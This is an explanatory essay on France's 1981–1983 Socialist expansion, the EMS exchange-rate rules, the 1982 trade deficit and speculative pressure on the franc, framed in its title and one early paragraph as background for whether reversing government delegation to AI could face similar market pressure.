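# France's 1981–1983 economic reversal under capital flight and currency pressure, and what it implies for reversing AI administration

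## France in 1981 and the rules of the European Monetary System

Between 1981 and 1983, France's newly elected Socialist government gave up the economic expansion at the centre of its programme under pressure on its currency. François Mitterrand won the presidency in May 1981 promising higher public spending, nationalisation and new jobs. Over the next twenty-two months, France ran a large external deficit, holders of francs repeatedly moved their money abroad, and the government devalued the franc three times. The European Monetary System (EMS), set up in 1979, committed member governments to keeping their currencies close to agreed exchange rates. In March 1983, Mitterrand decided to keep the franc in the EMS and accept the austerity that came with staying. The French call this the *tournant de la rigueur*, the turn to austerity.

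Historians dispute the reasons for the turn and even whether there was one. *Analyser la politique économique à partir de facteurs sociaux* (Eloire and Dallery, 2023), a study of the files of Mitterrand's advisers, reviews the main positions. Some writers hold that the government had no choice because it needed to pay for imports, and others that the party's leaders converted to market liberalism once in office. More recent historians note that the finance minister had already frozen some spending in October 1981 and that a first austerity plan followed in June 1982, which makes March 1983 look less like a sudden change of direction. The foundation that looks after Mitterrand's legacy goes further and prefers the word "consolidation" in *Les années décisives* (Institut François Mitterrand, 2022).

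Governments have begun to give AI systems some of the decisions that officials used to make, and a later government might want to return them to officials. How the pressure on France worked helps show whether investors, suppliers or foreign governments could make such a reversal as costly as the French expansion became.

### The economy Mitterrand inherited

France in 1981 was suffering from the second oil shock, the jump in oil prices that began in 1979. Growth had slowed while prices rose faster, a combination known as stagflation. *France's left-wing economic policy and the subsequent austerity turn*, an overview from Citéco, the economics museum in Paris, dates the stagflation from 1978. In an April 1982 note that Eloire and Dallery found in the presidential archives, Jérôme Vignon, an adviser at the finance ministry, wrote that industrial output had fallen by 3.6 per cent between the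 first quarter of 1980 and the first quarter of 1981, unemployment had risen by 280,000, and prices were climbing at 14 per cent a year.

*The Political Economy of French Economic Policy and the Transition to EMU* (De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry 1995) lists inflation of 14 per cent among the consequences of the Socialist expansion. Vignon's note gives the same rate for May 1981, before the expansion began, and the Institut François Mitterrand also treats it as inherited. Vignon worked for the new government and had some interest in making the starting point look bleak, but the timing is hard to dispute. The expansion may have kept inflation high, but it cannot have caused the initial rise to 14 per cent.

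In his first policy speech as prime minister, *Discours de Pierre Mauroy à l'Assemblée nationale*, Pierre Mauroy (1981) said that 1.8 million people were unemployed, including one in six young people. He also accused the outgoing government of hiding a budget deficit of more than 50 billion francs by announcing one of 30 billion. Even so, the public finances were not the weakest part of the economy. Eloire and Dallery, citing the historian Laurent Warlouzet, report that France's budget deficit seemed less serious than West Germany's.

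Industry was in worse trouble. According to the Institut François Mitterrand, industrial investment grew by nearly 10 per cent a year between 1968 and 1973, then shrank by about 2 per cent a year between 1974 and 1980. Industry added 569,000 jobs from 1968 to 1974 and lost 624,000 from 1975 to 1980. French firms were strong in textiles and steel, where world demand was slowing, and weak in electronics. Many bought their machine tools abroad, so raising production in France also raised imports. The institute is sympathetic to Mitterrand and has good reason to present the record of his predecessor, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, in a bad light. Eloire and Dallery, who have no such reason, agree that investment was weak and attribute this to the fall in company profits after the first oil shock of 1973. They add that at least one economist thinks France came through the two oil shocks no worse than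 other rich countries.

Oil made France's position fragile. According to *1983 : le « tournant » en question* (Galeazzi and Duchaussoy, 2011), each extra dollar on the oil price cost France five billion francs in its balance of payments, and energy purchases equalled more than 20 per cent of the value of its exports. Oil is priced in dollars, and the dollar was rising because the US Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to stop inflation at home.

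Finally, the franc was overvalued. If French prices rise by 14 per cent in a year and a neighbour's by 6 per cent, and the exchange rate doesn't change, French goods become about 7.5 per cent more expensive relative to the neighbour's. Mauroy told deputies that French inflation was two to three times that of some neighbouring countries, so a similar gap had been opening year after year.

Raymond Barre, prime minister from 1976 to 1981, had put lower inflation, external balance and a stable franc ahead of employment. According to de Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry, this policy failed. Inflation was still 9 per cent in 1978 and then rose steeply with oil prices, while unemployment grew throughout. French voters in 1981 had therefore already lived through several years of restraint with little benefit.

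### The election and the programme

Mitterrand beat Giscard d'Estaing on 10 May 1981 with 51.8 per cent of the vote and became the first Socialist president of the Fifth Republic, founded in 1958. He dissolved the National Assembly at once. In the elections of 14 and 21 June, the Socialists and their Left Radical allies won about 283 of the 491 seats, as NZPA-Reuter's *Mitterrand wins reform mandate* reported at the time, and the right lost power for the first time in more than two decades. A majority required 246 seats, so the Socialists could govern without the 44 Communist deputies. Mitterrand still brought four Communists into the government, the first to hold office since 1947.

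No defeat in parliament forced the government to change course in 1983. The president had a seven-year term and the Assembly a five-year one, and no opposition party could block a bill.

The Socialists had fought the election on the *110 Propositions for France*, a list of short pledges. The economic pledges included public works, social housing, 150,000 new public-sector jobs and another 60,000 in associations and local services, a higher minimum wage, a wealth tax, a move towards a 35-hour week and the nationalisation of nine industrial groups. Much of the rest had little to do with the economy. The original text, which the Institut François Mitterrand (2020) reproduces, includes full pensions for men at 60 and women at 55, a limit of 25 pupils per class, a single secular public education service, national service cut to six months, a francophone academy and closer relations with Quebec.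 The party also promised to abolish the death penalty and to shift power from Paris to local government.

By the 1981 election, the Socialists had changed their position on the currency, or at least had stopped stating it. The *Projet socialiste*, the party's 400-page statement of principle from 1980, attacked French membership of the EMS and called for devaluing the franc, which would have meant leaving the system for a time at least. It also called for state action to win back the home market for French industry and for measured protectionism. Eloire and Dallery point out that the election programme contained no proposal to devalue or to leave the EMS. Its twentieth proposition promised to defend the franc against speculation.

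Eloire and Dallery attribute the silence to a split in the party. Michel Rocard's followers wanted economic "realism" and strict management of the public finances, while those of Jean-Pierre Chevènement and Mitterrand spoke of a break with capitalism. Mitterrand's line had won at the party congress in Metz in April 1979, but a small team around Pierre Bérégovoy wrote the programme and looked for wording that everybody could accept. The government therefore had a clear mandate to expand the economy but no mandate on the exchange rate.

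According to the Institut François Mitterrand, Mitterrand privately decided before the second round not to devalue straight after the election, because devaluation would reward speculators and hurt the poorest. In his speech of 8 July, Mauroy publicly committed the government to defending the franc and keeping it in the EMS. In the same passage, he said the government would carry out its policy with *rigueur*, the word critics later used for the abandonment of that policy.

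### Trade, reserves and devaluation

A country's trade balance is the value of the goods it sells abroad minus the value of the goods it buys from abroad. The current account also includes services such as tourism, income such as interest and dividends, and transfers such as the wages that foreign workers send home. A country with a current account deficit spends more abroad than it earns there and must finance the difference. Its firms and government can borrow from foreigners or sell them assets. Failing that, the central bank can draw on its foreign exchange reserves, which are its holdings of dollars, marks and similar assets.

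Reserves can also be used to support the currency. When people want to sell more francs than others want to buy, the price of the franc falls unless somebody steps in. The Bank of France can step in by buying francs with dollars or marks, but only while it has those currencies or can borrow them.

Devaluation is a deliberate cut in the official value of a currency. At a round figure of 2.40 francs to the mark, a German machine priced at 10,000 marks costs a French factory 24,000 francs, and a French coat priced at 240 francs costs a German shopper 100 marks. If the government devalues so that a mark costs 2.64 francs, the machine rises to 26,400 francs and the coat falls to about 91 marks. French buyers should then import less and German buyers should buy more French goods. But import bills rise the next day, while factories and shoppers take months to change their habits, so a devaluation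 usually worsens the trade balance before improving it. It also raises prices at home, which is a serious problem in a country with 14 per cent inflation.

French politicians called these limits the "external constraint". De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry remark that the term's meaning was never entirely clear. Taken literally, it referred to the current account, meaning that a government cannot let the country keep buying more abroad than it can pay for. Politicians also used it more loosely for the need to adapt France to an open world economy. Here it means the current account limit and the need to hold the exchange rate.

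### The rules of the EMS

The heads of government of the nine countries then in the Community, meeting as the European Council, adopted the rules of the EMS in Brussels on 5 December 1978 (European Council, 1978). The system started in March 1979, and all of them except Britain joined its exchange-rate arrangement.

Each currency had a central rate in ECUs, a unit based on a basket of the members' currencies. The governments used these central rates to calculate a rate for every pair of currencies. The market price could move up to 2.25 per cent either side of that rate. Countries whose currencies had been floating beforehand could choose a margin of up to 6 per cent, as Italy did. With a rate of 2.40 francs to the mark, the mark could trade between about 2.35 and 2.45 francs.

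If the mark reached 2.45 francs, the upper limit of the band, the Bank of France had to sell marks and the Bundesbank, the West German central bank, had to buy francs, in whatever amounts it took to stop the mark rising further. This duty was harder on the Bank of France, because the Bundesbank could create marks without limit while the Bank of France had to obtain them. The European Council had provided for this with an unlimited credit line between central banks. The debts fell due 45 days after the end of the month in which the central bank had intervened, with a possible extension of three months for part of the sum. Marks borrowed on 10 March therefore came due in the middle of May. Longer-term loans were also available, up to 25 billion ECU for all members together. A country could thus use borrowed money to hold off an attack on its currency for some weeks, but if those who had sold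 the currency did not buy it back, the country was left with a debt and the same weak currency.

The governments also built in an early warning. When a currency had used up three quarters of its permitted movement against the ECU, they presumed that its government would respond by changing interest rates, other economic policies or the central rate. The rule was soft, because a government that did nothing had only to explain itself to the others.

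The rule on changing central rates was much stricter. A change, called a realignment, required the agreement of all participating countries, through a procedure that included the European Commission. It could lower some currencies while raising others. No member could set the size of its own devaluation, and any devaluation needed the consent of governments whose exporters stood to lose from it. France could devalue alone only by leaving the EMS and letting the franc float, with its value set by the market. It had already left the "snake", the looser currency arrangement that preceded the EMS, in 1974 and again in 1976.

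### The policy trilemma

Economists call the underlying difficulty a trilemma. A country can have any two of a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent monetary policy, but not all three.

Suppose interest rates in West Germany are 10 per cent and the French government, worried about unemployment, wants 6 per cent at home. Somebody with a million francs can earn 60,000 francs over the year in Paris or 100,000 in Frankfurt. If the exchange rate is fixed and nothing stops the transfer, it makes sense to sell the francs and buy marks. If enough people do so, the franc will fall to the bottom of its band and the Bank of France will start to lose reserves. The government can then forbid the transfers, let the franc fall, or give up its own monetary policy and raise interest rates to the German level.

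Expectations make the problem worse. If the same saver thinks the mark will cost 5 per cent more francs by the end of the year, a year in Frankfurt is worth about 155,000 francs. French interest rates would now have to exceed 15 per cent to keep the money in Paris, even though only the saver's expectations have changed. A similar effect was already visible in the spring of 1981, when French long-term interest rates peaked at the time of the presidential election. Eloire and Dallery take the peak as a direct sign of what the markets expected from the Socialists. They are probably right about the peak, although rates had been climbing since 1979 for other reasons.

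In 1981 France already had exchange controls, which legally limited buying foreign currency or taking money abroad. French governments lifted them only between 1986 and 1990, according to de Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry. In principle, the controls allowed Mitterrand to combine a fixed exchange rate with a monetary policy of his own, but how far he could do so in practice depended on how well they worked. Even perfect controls would not have changed the current account, because France would still have had to pay for imports such as oil.

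### The main people

- François Mitterrand, president of the Republic from May 1981, who took the final decisions on the franc.
- Pierre Mauroy, prime minister from May 1981 to July 1984.
- Jacques Delors, minister of the economy and finance, and the government's leading advocate of restraint.
- Laurent Fabius, budget minister under Delors, and prime minister from July 1984.
- Pierre Bérégovoy, head of Mitterrand's staff, then social affairs minister from mid-1982 and finance minister from July 1984.
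- Jean-Pierre Chevènement, leader of the party's left wing and minister for research, later also for industry.
- Michel Rocard, Mitterrand's rival on the party's moderate wing and minister for planning, who in May 1981 agreed with Chevènement on one thing: France should devalue at once, heavily and without asking its partners.

### Timeline, May 1981 to July 1984

- 10 May 1981: Mitterrand wins the presidential election.
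- 21 May 1981: Mitterrand takes office and appoints Mauroy prime minister.
- June 1981: The government begins the expansion.
- 14 and 21 June 1981: Voters elect a Socialist majority to the National Assembly.
- 8 July 1981: Mauroy presents the government's programme to the Assembly.
- 4 October 1981: First devaluation of the franc.
- October 1981: Delors obtains a freeze on 15 billion francs of public spending.
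- 11 February 1982: Mitterrand promulgates the nationalisation law.
- 9 June 1982: Mitterrand announces a "second phase" of policy at a press conference.
- June 1982: Second devaluation, with a temporary freeze on prices and wages.
- 27 September 1982: Mitterrand calls for lower charges on business in a speech at Figeac.
- 21 March 1983: EMS members agree the third devaluation in Brussels.
- 23 March 1983: Mitterrand publicly endorses the austerity plan.
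- 25 March 1983: The government adopts the plan.
- July 1984: Fabius replaces Mauroy as prime minister, and Bérégovoy becomes finance minister.

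## How the 1981 expansion widened the trade deficit

The government began the expansion on 3 June 1981, thirteen days after Mitterrand took office, by raising the minimum wage. Within a year it had carried out nearly all the social measures in the election programme. The expansion had little visible effect on France's foreign trade in 1981. In 1982 the trade deficit reached about 102 billion francs, according to Galeazzi and Duchaussoy, before shrinking to 62.5 billion in 1983 and 35.9 billion in 1984. The expansion contributed to the 1982 deficit but was probably not its main cause.

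### The measures

Fonteneau and Gubian (1985), in *Comparaison des relances françaises de 1975 et 1981-1982*, costed the measures one by one. Both were economists at the OFCE, a Paris research institute with its own model of the French economy. They put the June rise in the minimum wage at 10 per cent, of which 3.5 points only made up for inflation. Eloire and Dallery give 8 per cent, but ministers approved 10 per cent on 3 June. After further rises, the minimum wage was 38 per cent higher in money terms by March 1983. In July 1981 about 1.5 million people in industry, shops and services earned roughly the minimum, twice as many as a year earlier.

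The government raised family allowances by 25 per cent in July 1981, and by another 25 per cent in February 1982 for families with two children. It also raised housing allowances twice. The minimum old-age pension rose by 62 per cent, from 1,416 francs a month in May 1981 to 2,300 in July 1983, though inflation offset part of the increase.

Sources give different figures for the new public jobs. Eloire and Dallery write of 170,000 new civil servants. Pierre-Alain Muet, who worked at the OFCE at the time and later became a Socialist deputy, counts 143,000 public jobs in *En 1981, la gauche ne pouvait pas revenir au pouvoir sans appliquer* (2022). He adds that the government created only half of the 60,000 jobs it had promised in associations and local services. Fonteneau and Gubian's breakdown accounts for most of the difference between the two figures. They list 110,000 state posts, 35,000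 jobs in hospitals and social institutions, and 28,700 subsidised jobs, mostly in associations. The state and hospital jobs total 145,000, close to Muet's figure, and adding the subsidised jobs brings the total to about 174,000, close to Eloire and Dallery's.

In January 1982 the government issued an ordinance that shortened the working week from 40 hours to 39 and added a fifth week of paid leave. Tonneau and Pépin tracked the effects in a sample of companies for Economie et prévision (1983). According to Muet, output did not fall, but the change created about 60,000 jobs instead of the 100,000 economists had hoped for, because people produced more per hour. The government also lowered the retirement age to 60 for people with 37.5 years of contributions. Muet still defends this, since most workers of that generation had started very young and had paid in for well over 40 years by age 60.

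The nationalisation law of February 1982 brought industrial groups such as Thomson and Saint-Gobain, along with many banks, into public ownership. Buying a company's shares adds little to demand, so the money the state then put into its companies mattered more. Fonteneau and Gubian count 26 billion francs of new capital for public enterprises over 1981 and 1982, about two thirds of it for industrial firms in competitive markets.

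The government paid for part of this with new taxes, including a surtax on high incomes and a wealth tax. Fonteneau and Gubian estimated some of the main items as follows, in billions of francs.

| Item | 1981 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay from the higher minimum wage | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Family benefits | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Minimum old-age pension | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| New state jobs | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| Aid for house-building | 0.25 | 3.1 |
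| Revenue from new taxes | 6.3 | 14.7 |

Most of the spending came in 1982, because measures taken in the summer or autumn of 1981 cost little that year but had to be funded for the whole of the next.

### A smaller stimulus than Chirac's

Fonteneau and Gubian estimate that the expansion, net of new taxes, cost 0.25 per cent of GDP in 1981 and 1.45 per cent in 1982, or 1.7 per cent in all. By the same method, the stimulus Jacques Chirac introduced as prime minister in 1975 cost 2.3 per cent. *The Neoliberal Turn that Never Was* (Fulla 2023) gives lower figures of 1 per cent for 1981 and 2 per cent for 1975. The Socialist expansion is smaller in both comparisons. The historian Jean-Charles Asselain called it a *relance naine*, a dwarf expansion, in reply to the charge that the left had been reckless with public money.

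Raymond Barre's government had already loosened policy before the election. In February 1981 it abolished an extra health contribution on employees and gave farmers 4.1 billion francs in income support. Muet values this pre-election stimulus at half a point of GDP, which brings the total stimulus to about 2.2 per cent, much the same as Chirac's. On the day Mitterrand took office, the head of the finance ministry's forecasting department recommended a stimulus of around 0.75 per cent of national product. Fulla believes the government followed this advice, but by Fonteneau and Gubian's count it spent more than twice as much over two years.

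Chirac's measures were also easier to end. He made one-off payments to families and pensioners, gave companies temporary tax relief, and told ministries to commit their money for public works by 31 March 1976 or risk losing it. The Mauroy government raised pensions, benefits and the number of public employees, which cost money every year. Fonteneau and Gubian compare the 1975 stimulus to striking a piano key and the later one to climbing stairs. Chirac's stimulus faded by itself, but after 1982 the government would have to make cuts of a similar size to remove the extra demand.

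Other governments had also loosened their budgets when Chirac did in 1975. The OECD estimates that Japan deliberately loosened its budget that year by 2.6 per cent of national income, West Germany by 2.0, the United States by 1.8 and France by only 0.9. World trade picked up before the end of the year, and French exports grew by 10.7 per cent in 1976. In 1982, by contrast, West Germany tightened its budget by 1.5 per cent, Britain by 1.4 and Japan by 0.7. The United States loosened its budget that year, but its interest rates were very high.

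### French growth and foreign recession

A French pensioner who receives a higher pension spends part of the increase on imports, either directly, on a Japanese television for instance, or indirectly, by buying French goods made with imported oil and machine tools. French imports therefore grow with French incomes, while French exports depend mainly on incomes abroad. The trade balance need not change much if France and its customers grow at the same pace, but if only France grows, its imports rise without a matching rise in exports.

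In 1981 this had hardly begun. Jérôme Vignon's figures for ministers that November showed consumption up by 3.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter and imports down by 0.4 per cent. Factories were using about their usual share of capacity, so they had room to meet more of the demand themselves. Vignon was still worried, and told ministers that the deficit was growing with the United States, Japan and the European countries with strong currencies.

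Eloire and Dallery compiled growth and trade volumes from the European Commission's database, all as percentage changes on the previous year.

| | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **France:** GDP | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Imports | −1.4 | 3.6 | −2.7 | 3.4 |
| Exports | 4.9 | −1.1 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| **West Germany:** GDP | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Imports | −3.0 | −0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
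| Exports | 7.2 | 3.7 | −0.5 | 8.9 |
| **United States:** GDP | 2.5 | −1.8 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Imports | 2.6 | −1.3 | 12.6 | 24.3 |
| Exports | 1.2 | −7.7 | −2.6 | 8.2 |

In 1982 the French economy grew by 2.5 per cent while those of West Germany and the United States shrank. French imports rose by 3.6 per cent, but imports fell in West Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland, so French exporters were selling into shrinking markets. Muet blames the deterioration in trade on this gap between France and its partners.

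That explanation is mostly right, but recession abroad is unlikely to be the whole reason for France's poor result. West German exports grew by 3.7 per cent in the same year, while French exports fell. The comparison is imperfect because the two countries sold different goods to different customers. Still, an overvalued franc and weak industries probably contributed.

The expansion also produced only part of French growth. Fonteneau and Gubian, using the national accounts as they stood in 1985, put growth in 1982 at 1.8 per cent, lower than the later figure. They attribute 0.9 points to the Mauroy government's measures and 0.2 to Barre's. Changes in stocks added 1.4 points, because companies rebuilt the stocks they had run down in 1981 and a good harvest went into storage. Falling exports subtracted 0.6. They estimate that without the two governments' support, the French economy would hardly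 have grown in 1981 and 1982.

### The recovery ministers were counting on

Ministers knew that France already had a large trade deficit in the spring of 1981. They went ahead with the expansion because they expected the world economy to recover in 1982. French exports would then rise to pay for the extra imports, and growth would bring in the taxes to pay for the reforms. After leaving office in 1984, Pierre Mauroy argued that he had only been anticipating an upturn that French and OECD experts had predicted. He had an interest in saying so, but Muet also recalls that every forecast published in 1981 included a world recovery the following year, and Fonteneau and Gubian report that the international organisations expected one.

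France's foreign debt, still fairly low, was another reason for confidence. West Germany had stimulated its own economy in 1978 and 1979, and French exporters had benefited, so it was reasonable to hope that one country's expansion could support the others until they were ready to grow. Some observers were more sceptical. In an article written before the winter of 1981 and since republished by Contretemps, a left-wing critic pointed out that people who had expected the recovery in 1981 had already been wrong.

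The forecasters had underestimated how far governments would go to reduce inflation. The US Federal Reserve kept interest rates high, and European governments cut spending or raised taxes one after another. The American economy did not recover until 1983, when it grew by 4.6 per cent, followed by 7.2 per cent in 1984. The French government had begun its expansion about eighteen months too early, and whether it could have waited for the upturn remains in dispute.

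### Elasticities and the J-curve

The income elasticity of imports is the percentage by which import volume rises when national income grows by 1 per cent. If it is 1.5, then growth of 2 per cent raises imports by 3 per cent. The price elasticity of imports is the percentage by which import volume falls when import prices rise by 1 per cent. Exports have the same two elasticities, but they are measured using foreign customers' income and the price those customers pay in their own currency.

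*The Slowing of Growth in France* (2022), by Sébastien Charles, Thomas Dallery and Jonathan Marie, estimates that French imports and exports responded much more to income than to price between 1961 and 1993. Eloire and Dallery use this result to explain the 1982 trade deficit. They argue that growth in France raised imports, recession abroad held back exports, and the cheaper franc did little to offset either.

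A devaluation can reduce a trade deficit only if imports and exports respond enough to price changes. If trade starts out roughly balanced, their price elasticities must add up to more than 1, ignoring the minus signs, which economists call the Marshall-Lerner condition. If the sum is lower, the higher price of each import costs the country more than it gains from buying less and selling more.

Suppose France buys 1,000 of the German machines a year at 10,000 marks each and sells West Germany 100,000 of the French coats at 240 francs each. At 2.40 francs to the mark, imports and exports each come to 24 million francs. The government then devalues to 2.64 francs to the mark, as before. The amounts below are in millions of francs a year.

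| | Machines bought | Import bill | Coats sold | Export earnings | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the devaluation | 1,000 | 24.0 | 100,000 | 24.0 | 0 |
| Just after it | 1,000 | 26.4 | 100,000 | 24.0 | −2.4 |
| Later, with elasticities of 0.6 for imports and 0.7 for exports | 940 | 24.8 | 106,400 | 25.5 | +0.7 |
| Later, with elasticities of 0.2 for imports and 0.3 for exports | 980 | 25.9 | 102,700 | 24.7 | −1.2 |

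If buyers respond strongly enough, the trade balance drops at first and then climbs into surplus. Economists call this path the J-curve because it looks like the letter J on a graph. In the last row, the elasticities sum to only 0.5, and France ends up worse off than before it devalued.

According to Eloire and Dallery, the drop usually lasts between twelve and eighteen months. On that timing, the October 1981 devaluation would have worsened the deficit until at least October 1982, and the June 1982 devaluation until at least the middle of 1983.

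Charles, Dallery and Marie found that France did not meet the Marshall-Lerner condition over their period. Taken literally, this means the devaluations would never have improved the trade balance by themselves. But the result is an average over more than thirty years, and French trade recovered strongly after the large devaluations of 1958 and 1969. Muet argues that those two worked because governments combined them with austerity. He also thinks the oil shocks had lengthened the J-curve, because oil was now a large part of the import bill and factories and households could not quickly use less of it.

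Exporters could also weaken the effect of the devaluations by keeping their prices in marks unchanged and taking the gain as profit, which gave their customers no reason to buy more. Insee's *La compétitivité et les échanges extérieurs*, a 1983 forecast by the national statistics office, still described it as uncertain how far the devaluations had made French goods more competitive.

### How much of the deficit came from the expansion

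Fonteneau and Gubian estimated the effect of the expansion by running the OFCE's annual model with and without the government's measures. The expansion worsened the trade balance by 4.5 billion francs in 1981 and by 23 billion in 1982, or 0.65 per cent of GDP. It would have worsened it by 36 billion in 1983 if the government had not begun to correct its policy in June 1982. In return, France had about 225,000 more jobs in 1982 than it would otherwise have had.

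The 23 billion francs attributed to the expansion is less than a quarter of the 102 billion franc deficit. The rest must have come mainly from problems the expansion did not create, including the oil bill, the rising dollar, stagnant demand abroad and the weaknesses of French industry. Fonteneau and Gubian may have overstated the government's share, because they included extra building by town councils in their simulation, although councils usually invest more before local elections, which were due in 1983.

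In *L'économie française en 1981 et 1982*, an OFCE analysis, Charpin, Bûcher and colleagues (1983) found that higher domestic demand was worsening the external balance more directly than in the past. A model based on earlier spending patterns would therefore have underestimated how much the expansion worsened that balance. Such estimates depend on the equations behind them, but the economist Edmond Malinvaud defended the approach in his review of *Reflation and Austerity* (1990), the English edition of Fonteneau and Muet's book on the period. He thought that even critics of such models should accept their value in the hands of honest and shrewd analysts.

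Fonteneau and Gubian also ran their model for Chirac's stimulus, and the comparison is the best evidence that timing mattered. They found that his stimulus had worsened the trade balance by about 11 billion francs, or 0.75 per cent of GDP, a slightly larger share than the Socialist expansion did in 1982. But France's trading partners were also expanding during Chirac's stimulus, and the exports France sold them in 1976 offset much of the effect.

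### Current prices and volumes

Measured in current prices, France's external deficit was very large in 1982. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry put the current account deficit at more than 2 per cent of GDP, which people at the time considered excessive. OFCE's *L'effet des chocs conjoncturels sur le déficit commercial français* (2022) gives a broader measure, the amount that the whole country needed to borrow from abroad. This reached 4.5 per cent of value added in the third quarter of 1982, the highest figure since 1949 and slightly above the 4.3 per cent recorded in the quarter after the first Covid lockdown in 2020.

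Eloire and Dallery find that France's trade balance reached a record low in current prices but deteriorated much less in volume. To measure volumes, statisticians value each year's imports and exports at the prices of a fixed year, so that only changes in quantity count. In the example above, the import bill rises by 10 per cent on the day of the devaluation while the volume of imports stays the same. In 1982 France did import more, but import prices also rose faster than export prices, partly because of the devaluations and partly because French importers paid for oil in increasingly expensive dollars. By 1983 the balance was nearly back to zero even in current prices. Eloire and Dallery use the national accounts, which cover services such as tourism as well as goods, so their balance looks better than the 62.5 billion franc deficit for that year.

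Eloire and Dallery conclude that Mitterrand's advisers exaggerated the problem by relying on current prices. They have a point about the outlook, since part of the rise in import prices was the temporary first stage of the J-curve, and a government that mistook it for a permanent loss would cut spending more than it needed to. But ministers also had to know how much foreign currency France needed, and trade volumes did not measure that. Oil companies and German manufacturers wanted payment at 1982 prices, so the current-price figure was the right one for this purpose.

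## How money left France and how the state tried to stop it

France needed foreign currency both to cover its trade deficit and to supply anyone who wanted to sell francs. Savers, companies and investors who expected a devaluation tried to buy marks or dollars before it came. They did so most heavily after Mitterrand's election in May 1981, in the first half of 1982, and in the months before the realignment of March 1983. The government tightened exchange controls, spent its reserves and borrowed abroad. These measures delayed devaluation, but the government still had to devalue three times.

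### Who moved the money

French residents had little legal room to take their savings abroad, but they could carry banknotes over the border or disguise a transfer as payment for goods. Nobody could count how much they moved. Economists usually look for traces of this money in "errors and omissions", the balancing item that statisticians add when a country's recorded payments don't match. Galy (1986), who worked at the Bank of France, follows this practice in *The role of capital controls in France's economic policy*, but warns that the item increasingly reflected gaps in the trade statistics as well as illegal transfers.

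Foreigners who held francs were free to sell them. If the government had barred these sales, the franc would no longer have been convertible, and foreigners would have had little reason to hold it.

Companies could legally move much larger sums. A French factory might owe 10,000 marks for a German machine, payable in three months. If the manager expects the mark to rise from 2.40 to 2.64 francs, paying today saves 2,400 francs. A French exporter holding 10,000 marks has reason to wait before converting them, because they will buy 2,400 more francs after the devaluation. Economists call these changes in timing leads and lags. Mathis (1981), in *L'évolution des mouvements de capitaux à court terme*, gives importers and exporters the key role in short-term movements of money into and out of France from 1967 to 1978.

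Small changes in when traders bought and sold foreign currency had a large effect because France traded so much. Suppose importers buy 60 billion francs' worth of foreign currency a month and exporters bring home 50 billion, round figures close to France's trade in goods in 1982. If importers pay two weeks early and exporters sell their earnings two weeks late, the Bank of France has to supply an extra 55 billion francs' worth of foreign currency, or about 8 billion dollars at the July 1982 exchange rate. France's foreign currency reserves were about 13.3 billion dollars at the end of that month, according to figures in Cross (1983), *Treasury and Federal Reserve Foreign Exchange Operations*, a half-yearly report to the US Congress.

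This kind of outflow normally reverses after a devaluation, when importers go back to paying on time and exporters sell the foreign currency they have kept. But Cross found that relatively little money came back after the June 1982 devaluation, because traders doubted the new rate would last.

People who owned no francs could still bet against the currency by borrowing them. *Is There a Safe Passage to EMU* (Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz, 1995) describes how this works. A fund manager agrees to sell a bank francs for marks in a month's time, at a price set now. To avoid being left with francs that may have lost value, the bank borrows francs today, sells them for marks, and holds the marks for the fund manager. A month later, it repays its loan with the fund manager's francs. The bank has therefore sold francs a month before the fund manager delivers any, and during an attack the only buyer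 is the central bank.

When Eichengreen and colleagues cancel out the loans between banks in this chain, they are left with a loan of francs from banks in France to borrowers abroad. A pension fund can sell its French bonds only once, but banks can keep lending francs abroad for as long as the central bank supplies new ones to hold down domestic interest rates. During the crisis of 1992 and 1993, after France had abolished its controls, the Bank of France's reserve losses moved closely with French banks' lending of francs abroad. In 1981 the law forbade that lending, so the timing of companies' payments probably mattered more than borrowed francs.

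### How much money left

Over whole years, the outflow was modest. France's balance on direct investment, which covers purchases of companies and factories, went from a surplus of 0.6 billion francs in 1980 to a deficit of 11.9 billion in 1981 and 9.8 billion in 1982, according to Galy. The deficit shrank to 1.6 billion in 1983. Some of this outflow was presumably ordinary expansion by French firms. Even if all of it was capital flight, the 1982 figure was less than a tenth of that year's trade deficit.

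Short-term money moved in both directions. Galy used IMF statistics to measure private short-term flows, including errors and omissions, as a share of French exports and imports in each quarter from 1981 to 1984. France had a small average inflow of 1.7 per cent of trade, perhaps because some people brought money back after each devaluation. But the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a quarter from that average, was 4.9 per cent. A quarter that much worse than average had an outflow of 3.2 per cent of trade, or a little over 10 billion francs on the round figures above.

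Quarterly statistics understate the danger because money could leave and return within the same three months. The realignments of June 1982 and March 1983 both came less than three weeks before the end of a quarter. The Bank of France needed enough foreign currency to get through its worst day, even if the money returned later.

### The speculator's arithmetic

On 21 March 1983, EMS members raised the central rate of the mark by 5.5 per cent and cut that of the franc by 2.5 per cent, which raised the price of a mark in francs by 8.2 per cent (1.055/0.975). A speculator who had borrowed 10 million francs a week earlier and bought marks at the old central rate would have held marks worth 10.82 million francs at the new one. The bet would have made money as long as the week's interest was below 820,000 francs, or 8.2 per cent a week, which is 427 per cent a year. Interest earned on the marks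 raises the break-even rate to roughly 430 per cent.

In a realignment, market exchange rates could jump by less than central rates. Before the realignment, a mark could cost at most about 2.90 francs, the upper limit of the old band. The new band ran from about 3.00 to 3.14 francs. If the franc went from the bottom of its old band to the top of its new one, the mark rose by only 3.4 per cent. Something similar probably happened in June 1982, since Cross reports that after that realignment the franc was near the top of the new band and the mark was at the bottom.

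The table gives the annual interest rate at which the March 1983 bet breaks even, leaving out interest on the marks.

| Length of the loan | If the mark rises 8.2 per cent | If the mark rises 3.4 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 3,000% | 1,260% |
| Three days, over a weekend | 1,000% | 420% |
| One week | 427% | 179% |
| One month | 98% | 41% |
| Three months | 33% | 14% |

These rates are derived from the size of the realignment and are not market quotations. They hold only if the speculator knows the realignment's date. But they explain why anyone lending francs for a few days could charge several hundred per cent a year and still find borrowers.

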